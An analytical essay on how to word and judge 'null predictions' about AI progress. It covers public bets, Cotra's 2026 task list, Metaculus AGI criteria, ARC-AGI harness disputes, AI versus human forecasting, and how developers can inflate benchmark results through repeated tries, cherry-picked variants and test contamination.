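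By February 2026 Litt expected to lose the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quoted his statement, which described the bet a little differently from the version Besiroglu had recorded. Litt described papers comparable to the best few of 2025, produced at a cost comparable to that of human experts, and did not mention number theory. A great AI paper in geometry would therefore meet Litt's version but not Besiroglu's.

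Litt conceded in early August 2026, days after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had made significant progress on several long-standing problems. He told Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that the event he had bet against had not yet happened but he expected it very soon. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models did excellent work in a small part of mathematics and made up for missing human skills with superhuman ones. His concession is a forecast, and strictly the null prediction can still hold until 2030, but the forecast deserves weight because he was the judge and conceding cost him money.

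Caplan, Vitor and Litt all based their bets on weaknesses that AI had at the time, but they were wrong about how long those weaknesses would last.

### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, listed ten things she was fairly sure AI could not yet do. She gave five about an 80% chance of becoming possible by the end of the year and the other five about a 20% chance. The harder five are therefore null predictions, each made with about 80% confidence. On 13 August she graded the list on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

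| Task | Chance given | Verdict in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon, or a game as hard, as well as a typical ten-year-old, using a simple harness | 80% | Done: Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play |
| Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear: Fable thought it had probably happened, Sol thought not |
| Make a coherent four-minute video with two characters from one paragraph | 80% | Not yet, but on track |
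| Make a two-hour visual novel (a simple choose-your-own-adventure game) as good as the worst that sell | 80% | Probably done |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done: several systems got perfect scores |
| Win the card game Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | 20% | Not done |
| Organize a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not done |
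| Make a film of over ten minutes that Cotra could not easily tell from a festival entry | 20% | Not yet, but possible by December |
| Make a long text adventure or visual novel that matches or beats a favourite of Cotra's | 20% | Clearly not done |
| Write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | 20% | Done "in spirit" |

The list stays open until midnight Pacific time on 31 December. Cotra does not appear to have graded it again, so as of early December the verdicts on the unfinished tasks are still based on evidence from August. The verdict on the four-minute video is the most likely to be out of date, because she expected AI to manage it by the end of the year.

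By Cotra's probabilities, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks, four from the easier group and one from the harder. By August it had done or probably done three of the easier ones and, in spirit, one of the harder. Completing the video task would bring the total to five. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, yet the final count may be close to her forecast. Even completing all the easier tasks and two of the harder ones would not prove her badly wrong. If the tasks were independent, her figures would give about a 9% chance of a result at least that good, and the true chance is higher because progress on one task tends to come with progress on others.

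The two party items show that the lack of a reported success means more for some tasks than for others. Many people would pay for an AI that could plan a wedding unaided, so Cotra was confident that she would have heard of the first one. There is much less incentive to have an AI run a children's party. An agent might already be able to do it, but only with more setup and expense than any parent would accept. In January she had said that where a test was impractical, she would rely on the judgment of friends who know what current AI can do.

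The mathematics item was harder to grade because it combined two abilities, doing the research and writing the paper. Over the summer, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had confirmed them. When Cotra announced that her prediction had failed, several people objected that an agent could not explain its research well enough to write the paper by itself. The objection was fair, because her wording was "write a paper that could get published". The prediction also named no referee, and because it said "could", people had to guess whether a journal would have accepted the paper.

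She settled on "in spirit" because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she wrote the item. AI systems have proved much more famous theorems since August, which strengthens the mathematical half of her verdict but does not show that the agents write well. Two predictions would have avoided this problem, one about proving a theorem and another about a journal accepting a text that no person had edited. A ruling "in spirit" is easier to trust when it goes against the person making it, as hers did.

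Cotra's Slay the Spire prediction appears in two forms. The Effective Altruism Forum copy of her January post set the bar at the win rate of "a top player", with some time for the AI to learn. The August post quotes the prediction as a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", with comparable practice time for the AI. The second bar is lower, because the best players have practiced for far longer than 50 hours. Cotra may have clarified the wording on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, after the forum copy was made, or she may have changed it when she graded the prediction.

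The difference in wording has not mattered so far. In the results she cited, agents with a harness built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. The game newsletter Bayjinger estimates that strong players win more than 60% of runs at the highest difficulty. In May, traders on Manifold's *LLM agent is able to reliably beat Slay the Spire 2* (2026) gave a 42% chance that an agent would meet a much easier threshold, reliably winning three runs in a row at the lowest difficulty, by the end of 2027. But if an agent reaches the level of a 50-hour player before the new year, the two wordings could give opposite results.

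Cotra's January post also contained numerical forecasts, and the one on time horizons soon looked too low. The longest time horizon METR had measured was 4 hours 49 minutes. She predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours. The newsletter *AI #157* said this mostly invalidated forecasts such as hers, but warned that the figure was very noisy. Cotra largely agreed. In a follow-up on Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by December, though she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it.

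The forecaster may have revised her original forecast too far. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That is close to the original forecast, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough, and companies have stronger models that they have not released.

For 2025, she overestimated nearly every benchmark score but underestimated leading AI companies' annualized revenue, predicting $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. She still placed third of 421 entrants in the survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed.

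Cotra cautioned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks may also be disproportionately easy for AI. This caveat applies to every null prediction. A precise description of success gives developers something to train on and lets an agent check its own work. Olympiad problems have both advantages, which organizing a wedding lacks. AI can therefore pass a list of clear thresholds faster than it improves at the vaguer work that makes up most jobs. For this reason, Cotra did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events in 2026, such as the near-total automation of AI research, to which she had given 10%.

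### Marcus and Brundage on the end of 2027

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed in December 2024 on a broader test. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. He gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins. Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for those terms to be fair to him, and they warn readers not to infer Marcus's own beliefs from the odds.

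The two men will choose a panel of judges together. A task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. This prevents Marcus from winning just because a task had no commercial value, but the judges may have to rule on things that never happened. A reader of Marcus's newsletter pointed out that the terms do not state how often a system must succeed, so a fluke, such as a single legal brief free of invented cases, might count.

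Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged him correct and thought AI could perhaps pass only the reading task. The judges have not yet ruled on anything, so the next table shows the position in late 2026 as inferred from public evidence.

| Task | Evidence by late 2026 | Would it pass now? |
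|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its humour and plot twists | No well-known test matches the wording | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Taylor thought this perhaps possible in 2025 | Probably |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions | Depends on how many must be free of errors | Unclear |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Near-perfect on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness, but weak at Slay the Spire 2 | Possibly |
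| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Depends on how many must be free of errors | Unclear |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | AI writes far larger programs, but "bug-free" is a severe standard | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Cotra still called AI agents' writing poor in August | Unlikely |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The same weakness applies | Unlikely |
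| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | AI has solved major problems in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize | Arguable |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that software can check | Agents already produce machine-checked proofs of new theorems | Probably |

Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the tasks. If it fails the book and screenplay tasks, it must pass all the others, including making a discovery that the judges accept as worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus therefore looks more likely to win, even though AI has improved a great deal since they made the bet. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance. His victory would be weak evidence that progress had been slow, because he would win even if AI could do seven of the tasks.

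*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a newer wager, agreed by five people in August, that does not depend on matters of taste. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that inflation-adjusted US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other staked $240,000 that it will not. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession does not count. At these odds, Moll's side profits on average only if the chance of such growth is below 20%.

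### Why famous wagers are a poor sample

Sceptics about AI have lost most of the best-known bets, but those bets may not be representative. Few people are confident enough to bet and able to agree on terms with an opponent, so the same people can appear on both sides. Barnett and Besiroglu, who bet on AI against Caplan and Litt, had earlier taken the cautious side together. In the wager that Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* tracked, they bet that AI would reach no more than one of a list of milestones by the end of 2025. People also remember reversals, such as an AI passing a professor's exam that it had earlier failed, better than null predictions that hold, because those usually end with nothing happening.

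Some confident claims never become bets. In 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus publicly challenged him to a wager, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Taylor later judged Musk's prediction mostly false. Most of the other predictions about 2025 on Taylor's list also overestimated AI progress. One gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would that year solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Null predictions opposing these failed claims would have held. Taylor warns, however, that the list is skewed toward overestimates, because people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI.

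The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, provides a less selective record. It makes six to ten predictions each year and grades all of them in the next edition. By its latest edition, it had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate was 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

Nearly all of these were predictions that something would happen within about a year, so each can be reversed into a null prediction. A partial hit usually means that events went in the right direction but failed a specific condition, so the null version would have held under the exact wording. On that reading, null predictions would have been right in 36 of 69 cases (52%), and in 7 of the 16 research predictions made up to 2024. These results are much more even than the famous wagers suggest, but they don't give a base rate for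 AI capabilities. Many of the 69 concern company deals, chips or politics, and the review's writers deliberately choose unlikely events because predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing".

They also grade themselves, though they publish a reason for each verdict and do not edit the original wording. At least one verdict looks strict. They had predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off and marked the prediction a miss when investment roughly doubled, though a commentator joked in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* that merely doubling was a kind of trailing off by AI standards.

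The failed predictions were wrong more about timing than direction. In 2023 the review predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. Nobody did, so the null prediction would have held, but spending passed that level later.

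## Is a strict or a weak wording better?

The robot dinner prediction could have been shorter: "No robot will cook a meal in a home kitchen before 2029." A machine that reheated a frozen lasagne would prove that version false, although nobody doubted that a machine could do it. The full version, with three courses, an unfamiliar kitchen and three named chefs as judges, could be too strict. A robot might cook well in thousands of homes and still fail the test because one chef disliked one course.

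Under a weak wording, which sets few or easy conditions, a system may breach the prediction without having the ability of interest. A strict wording sets many or demanding conditions, so the prediction may stand even after the ability has in substance arrived. Clearer writing can reduce both errors, but most added conditions make the first rarer and the second more common.

### What each added condition does

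Suppose a breach requires four things to happen by the deadline, each with an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all four happen is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If they are fully correlated, so that either all of them happen or none does, the chance is 80%, the maximum. The minimum is 20%, in the unlikely case that at most one of them can fail to happen. Someone who expects AI to manage each item on a list may therefore still expect the null prediction about the whole list to hold.

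AI abilities are usually closer to fully correlated than to independent, but some conditions depend on circumstances that better models do not make more likely, such as whether a certain contest still takes place or whether a developer discloses its training data. The chance of meeting every condition on a list cannot exceed the chance of meeting the least likely one, so one such condition can keep a null prediction from being refuted however good AI becomes.

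Counting any one of the four events as a breach has the opposite effect, raising the chance of a breach to 99.8% if the events are independent.

### Who gains, and which error costs more

A sceptic who bets on a null prediction gains from a strict wording, because each added condition gives the AI another way to fail, while the person on the other side of the bet gains from a weak one. A company may want a weak wording for the claim in its advertising and a strict one for the promise that would oblige it to delay a release.

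People who want to persuade others should make the opposite choice. In the invented example below, the weak wording detects the ability 95% of the time when it is present, but gives a false alarm 40% of the time when it is absent. The strict wording detects the ability only half the time, but its false alarm rate is 2%.

| Result | Chance if the ability is present | Chance if it is absent | Even odds of its presence become |
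|---|---|---|---|
| Weak wording breached | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| Weak wording held | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| Strict wording breached | 50% | 2% | 96% |
| Strict wording held | 50% | 98% | 34% |

If a sceptic's strictly worded prediction holds, that is little evidence that the ability is missing, because the prediction would hold half the time even if the ability had arrived. A weakly worded prediction that holds is much better evidence. A breach is more useful to an enthusiast when the wording is strict, because sceptics can easily dismiss the breach of a weakly worded prediction.

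The better wording depends on what people will do with the result. Suppose a company must decide whether to add safeguards, and overlooking a dangerous ability would be ten times as bad as adding them needlessly. It should add them if the probability that the ability exists is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If that probability starts at 50%, it falls below 9% when a weakly worded null prediction holds, but only to 34% when a strictly worded one holds. In the second case, the company should still add the safeguards.

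A scientist who wants to announce a new ability faces different risks. If a false announcement would do nine times as much damage as a late one, the scientist should wait until the ability is 90% likely to be real, and only a breach of the strict wording makes it that likely. A safety trigger therefore usually needs a weak wording, and a scientific claim a strict one. But a trigger's wording can be too weak, because a trigger that keeps going off for harmless models is expensive, and staff may stop taking it seriously.

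### Metaculus's two questions about general AI

The forecasting platform Metaculus has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive, one on "weakly general AI" and a stricter one on "general AI". Each requires a single unified system to meet four conditions. "Unified" means, for example, that the system that takes the exam can also explain its answers. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the stricter question on the platform Manifold, lists its criteria in full.

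| Question | Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal | Disputed |
| Weakly general AI | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | Almost certainly met |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score met; data limit probably not |
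| Weakly general AI | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | No well-known demonstration |
| General AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine | No well-known demonstration |
| General AI | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions | No well-known demonstration |
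| General AI | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | Average met; every subject less certain |
| General AI | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Probably within reach |

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four weaker conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But those are three different models, and the question requires a single system to meet all four conditions. A 2026 model would surely beat GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the written tests, but someone still has to test one on all four.

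The SAT condition shows how a sensible precaution can leave a question unresolved. The limit of ten exams was meant to exclude models that had memorised the answers. Developers now train models on enormous collections of web text, which probably contain far more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish the contents. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude. If the SAT condition is read literally, Claude could still fail it in the same year as that proof.

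The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which programs tried to pass as human. It has not run since 2019, and no program ever won the silver medal. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, depended on the prize. Its five forecasters had a median date of July 2031, but Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous". The question on weakly general AI can still be resolved because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the silver medal, though a judge now has to decide what type that was.

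*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who can look for whatever gives the machine away. The judge can easily do this by asking for something that commercial chatbots refuse to do, so a model's safety training could make it fail a test of its intelligence.

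Readers who looked closely at the conditions had an advantage. When a trader opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. Another trader bet on "no", citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. By Mollick's count, the *Montezuma's Revenge* condition was still unmet four months after the forecast date.

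The same question is also too weak in one respect. A developer could train one model specifically on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and the Atari game, and it might pass all three while being poor at everything else. Even the stricter question may be too weak. A handful of traders put the chance of that at 76% in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* The market's creator worried that a rigid model that couldn't develop new abilities for itself might still count.

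The stricter question can also be resolved surprisingly easily. A full demonstration would settle it, but so would a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system can meet the four conditions, or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts whom the author chooses. Greg Brockman's remark in September that he personally thought AGI had arrived would not qualify, because he did not mention any of the conditions.

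### ARC-AGI with and without limits

In each puzzle of the original ARC-AGI benchmark, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The benchmark's organisers offered a grand prize for an AI system that reached 85%.

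In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzles within the public leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% when OpenAI used 172 times as much computing power. Neither score was eligible for the ARC Prize, which required contestants to run their systems offline on limited hardware through the contest site Kaggle, using a different hidden set of puzzles. A prediction that no AI would reach 85% before 2025 was therefore wrong if it allowed unlimited spending, but correct if it applied only to systems run under the prize rules.

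The organisers then moved to a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. The best contest entry in 2025 scored 24%, at $0.20 per task. In *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, ARC Prize kept the 85% target for 2026, again within Kaggle's limits, but promised the grand prize to the top scorer even if no one reached the target, because this was the benchmark's last contest. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% and that the winner scored 91.25%.

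Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It used an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors, and finished within twelve hours. Contestants passed 85% on the harder puzzles with very little hardware, two years after o3 needed a huge budget to pass that mark on the easier ones.

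Whether the compute limit was a good condition depends on the claim being tested. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A score that costs a fortune in computing is weak evidence of AGI in that sense. But someone worried about what a rich government or company could do with AI in December 2024 would have learned more from o3's expensive result.

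The disagreement over ARC-AGI-3, an interactive benchmark, is about memory. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes and discards its private reasoning after each action. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with this harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the low score reflected the harness. The two settings preserve the model's reasoning between actions and summarise old material when it grows too long. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

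ARC Prize now reports results from both the standard harness and a "provider adapter", which lets a model use its developer's own memory features.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The best standard score in early December is 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2, so the choice of harness determines both which company appears to be ahead and whether any model has reached a 90% threshold.

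Results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggest that the standard harness mostly exposed a loss of memory. Across six levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. Every adapter run also cost less than the cheapest standard run, so more computing power does not explain the higher scores.

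A person playing these games remembers their own reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter lets the model do the same without telling it anything about the games, so the higher score is better evidence of whether the model has the ability. ARC Prize still has a fair reason to keep the standard harness, because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark under those conditions too. Adding other tools would change the test more. In a third setup, Astra could write and run its own code, which the human testers could not do. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

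A wording can also be strict in one respect and lenient in another. Contestants in the ARC-AGI-3 contest had limited hardware and no internet access, but they could design their own harness. In Frieder's system, for instance, agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. The winner scored 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though the comparison is rough because the two scores come from different sets of games. The contest was stricter than the standard harness about computing power and more lenient about memory.

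### Can AI forecast world events better than people?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They add in brackets that this applies particularly to teams of humans, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes this null prediction in full.

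They argue that human limitations in chess leave a lot of room for a machine to do better, whereas world events involve so much chance that no forecaster can remove most of the error. They think trained people are already close to the limit. If so, AI should catch up with the best people and then level off.

The most favourable evidence for AI comes from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which no AI had done before.

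AI would have to do meaningfully better than superforecasters to breach the prediction, so parity is not enough. The comparison is also indirect, because the institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and a statistical adjustment has to account for differences between those questions and the ones that AI systems answer now. The institute acknowledged that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

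Apparent leads can also disappear. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April. With hundreds of entries, some will come out ahead by luck, so a wording that any AI could breach by leading once would be very weak.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* objects to the human side of the comparison, saying that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Normally they discuss questions and revise their answers, and randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. The company also complains that many of the questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, have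 little to do with geopolitics.

Another objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. But the same objection applies to the human record. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested ForecastBench's entrants against the prices available to them as of 11 August. After a correction for the 527 tests, none reliably did better than the price, and the two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecaster median. On those questions, neither the best AI nor the typical superforecaster has clearly added anything to the market.

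In four quarterly Metaculus contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots every time, although one of the gaps was within the margin of error. Those results are now more than a year old. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, humans took the first two places and a bot made by the company Preseen came third. That tournament had only about fifty questions, so luck mattered a great deal, and one of Preseen's bots was in fortieth place partway through the summer Cup.

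| Whom AI has to beat | Latest evidence | Does the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Most trained individuals without AI | AI roughly level with the median superforecaster | Probably not |
| The median superforecaster, working alone | Parity on ForecastBench, no clear lead | Yes, narrowly |
| The best individuals | Humans first and second in the spring Metaculus Cup | Yes |
| Teams of professionals | Human team won all four contests up to mid-2025 | Yes, when last tested |
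| Teams with automated tools | No direct test found | Unknown |

The top row corresponds to a weaker version by Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*. They gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026, AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans working without AI. Beating superforecasters would count, and so would beating a respected platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket on a representative set of questions. AI has not clearly done either, but the main condition looks satisfied. A system that matches the median superforecaster does about as well as people selected for their exceptional accuracy, so it probably does better than most trained people.

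The prediction in the bottom row may be impossible to disprove. If "simple automated tools" includes a current language model, a human team could copy the AI's forecast whenever they couldn't improve on it. The AI could then win only if the team's changes made its forecasts worse. Narayanan and Kapoor probably had simpler tools in mind, such as spreadsheets, but they did not say so.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds as published, mainly because of the word "meaningfully". Parity with the best people cannot settle the dispute, because AI would reach it whether it was about to overtake them or had hit a natural limit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the answer should be decisive within about two years. If AI stays level with the best people for that long, the idea of a limit will look much stronger.

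### Declaring both wordings together

An author who cannot choose between a strict and a weak wording can publish both. Cotra did this with her ten tasks for 2026, which form five pairs. *hurtling through 2026*, the forum copy of her August review, labels the two tasks in each pair "low end" and "high end".

By August, AI had met both her low and high thresholds in mathematics, though the high one only "in spirit", but in making story games it had probably met only the low one. If she had set only the low threshold in each field, AI's progress in the two would have looked much the same.

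The invented error rates from earlier can be used to estimate what is gained by declaring both a strict and a weak version. Suppose the strict version includes every condition of the weak one, so it fails only when the weak one also fails. Starting from even odds, the probability that the ability exists falls to 8% if both versions hold and rises to 96% if both fail. If only the weak one fails, the probability is 54%, so the result is little help in judging whether the ability exists, but it points to the conditions that AI has not met.

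This works only if every system that meets the strict version also meets the weak one. Metaculus's two questions don't satisfy that condition, because the stricter one doesn't require playing an Atari game or limit the SAT exams in the training data. A system could therefore qualify as "general AI" without qualifying as "weakly general".

One objection is that each side will cite the version that suits it, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model had saturated the benchmark with 99.9%, but left out the lower score of 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasized the lower score. Both figures were correct, but someone who read only the announcement would have come away with a very different impression from someone who read only the article.

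Two published numbers are still better than one, because anyone who hears the first can look up the second. The ARC-AGI-3 pair was also not a fair trial of the method. ARC Prize did not announce that it would report both harnesses until September, after OpenAI had complained about the standard one, and nobody had agreed beforehand what a high score in one and a low score in the other would mean. An author who declares a pair should settle in advance what a split result would mean. A company could promise to add safeguards if the weak version fails, and to describe the model as having the ability only if the strict version fails. Quoting the convenient number would then change neither the safeguards nor the description.

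Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would also benefit from having a weak and a strict version. The weak version could be that no AI system will beat the median of individual superforecasters, working alone and without AI, by a stated margin on a fixed set of geopolitical questions. The strict version could replace those individuals with teams that may confer, update their forecasts and use spreadsheets and web search, but not language models. If AI beat the individuals but not the teams, people could argue about what teamwork adds instead of which humans the prediction was about.

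## How can a declared threshold be gamed?

A robot maker that wanted to breach the dinner prediction could find out which dishes the three chefs like and train its robot almost entirely on those. If a breach would bring unwelcome regulation, the company could withhold its best robot from the test. Someone with money on the result could look for a gap in the wording, or ask a friend at the company how the robot was doing in practice runs.

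Developers can game a threshold by forcing a breach or avoiding one. Forecasters and traders usually cannot change what a model does, but they can profit from loose criteria or learning a result early. Gaming in this broad sense doesn't always involve bad intent, because a developer can unknowingly train a model on test questions.

### Developers who want a breach

The simplest method is to give the model many tries and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. A model that solves a task on 5% of tries has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of solving it at least once in 20 independent tries. If this held for every task in a benchmark, the developer could report either 5% or 64% for the same model. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to misunderstand it again. The higher score is fair when software can pick out the right answer, as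 it can with a machine-checked proof, but misleading when a user would have to read all twenty answers and already know which one was correct.

Developers can also test many versions of a model and report only the best result. Suppose ten variants each have a true score of 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a score, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The best of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so the reported score is about 2.8 points too high on average. If a breach requires 83%, a single variant has about a 5% chance of scoring that high by chance, and at least one of the ten has about a 40% chance. The effect is smaller when variants miss the same questions, as variants of one model often do.

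Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this kind of selection in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical formula turns the votes into scores. The researchers analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that some developers had tested variants privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Google had ten private variants in the first three months of that year, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

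To see how much this could help, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores differ. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

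Arena is probably closer to the truth about the effect of luck alone. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of roughly 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 equally good variants would then start with a score about 20 points too high. That is enough to pass several competitors, but it is far less than 100 points.

Variants also differ in real quality. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, Arena argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job, which is a reasonable defence when people use the benchmark to choose a product. But the programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first reply had skipped over the cherry-picking, and that the unpublished scores would have shown how well companies were doing at building useful models. Only a variant that is really better can genuinely breach a null prediction, but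 outsiders who see a single score can't tell whether the variant was better or just lucky.

A developer can also enter different variants in different tests. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A prediction with several conditions could then appear to have failed even though no single model had met them all. Metaculus guards against this by requiring a "unified" system.

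Training on the test questions can raise a score by more than picking a lucky variant does. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. After training on material that included three full copies of each of six benchmarks, the model averaged 53.3% on them, compared with 42.5% after training on a similar amount of clean material. But a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%. So a high score alone cannot show whether a developer cheated or trained the model for longer.

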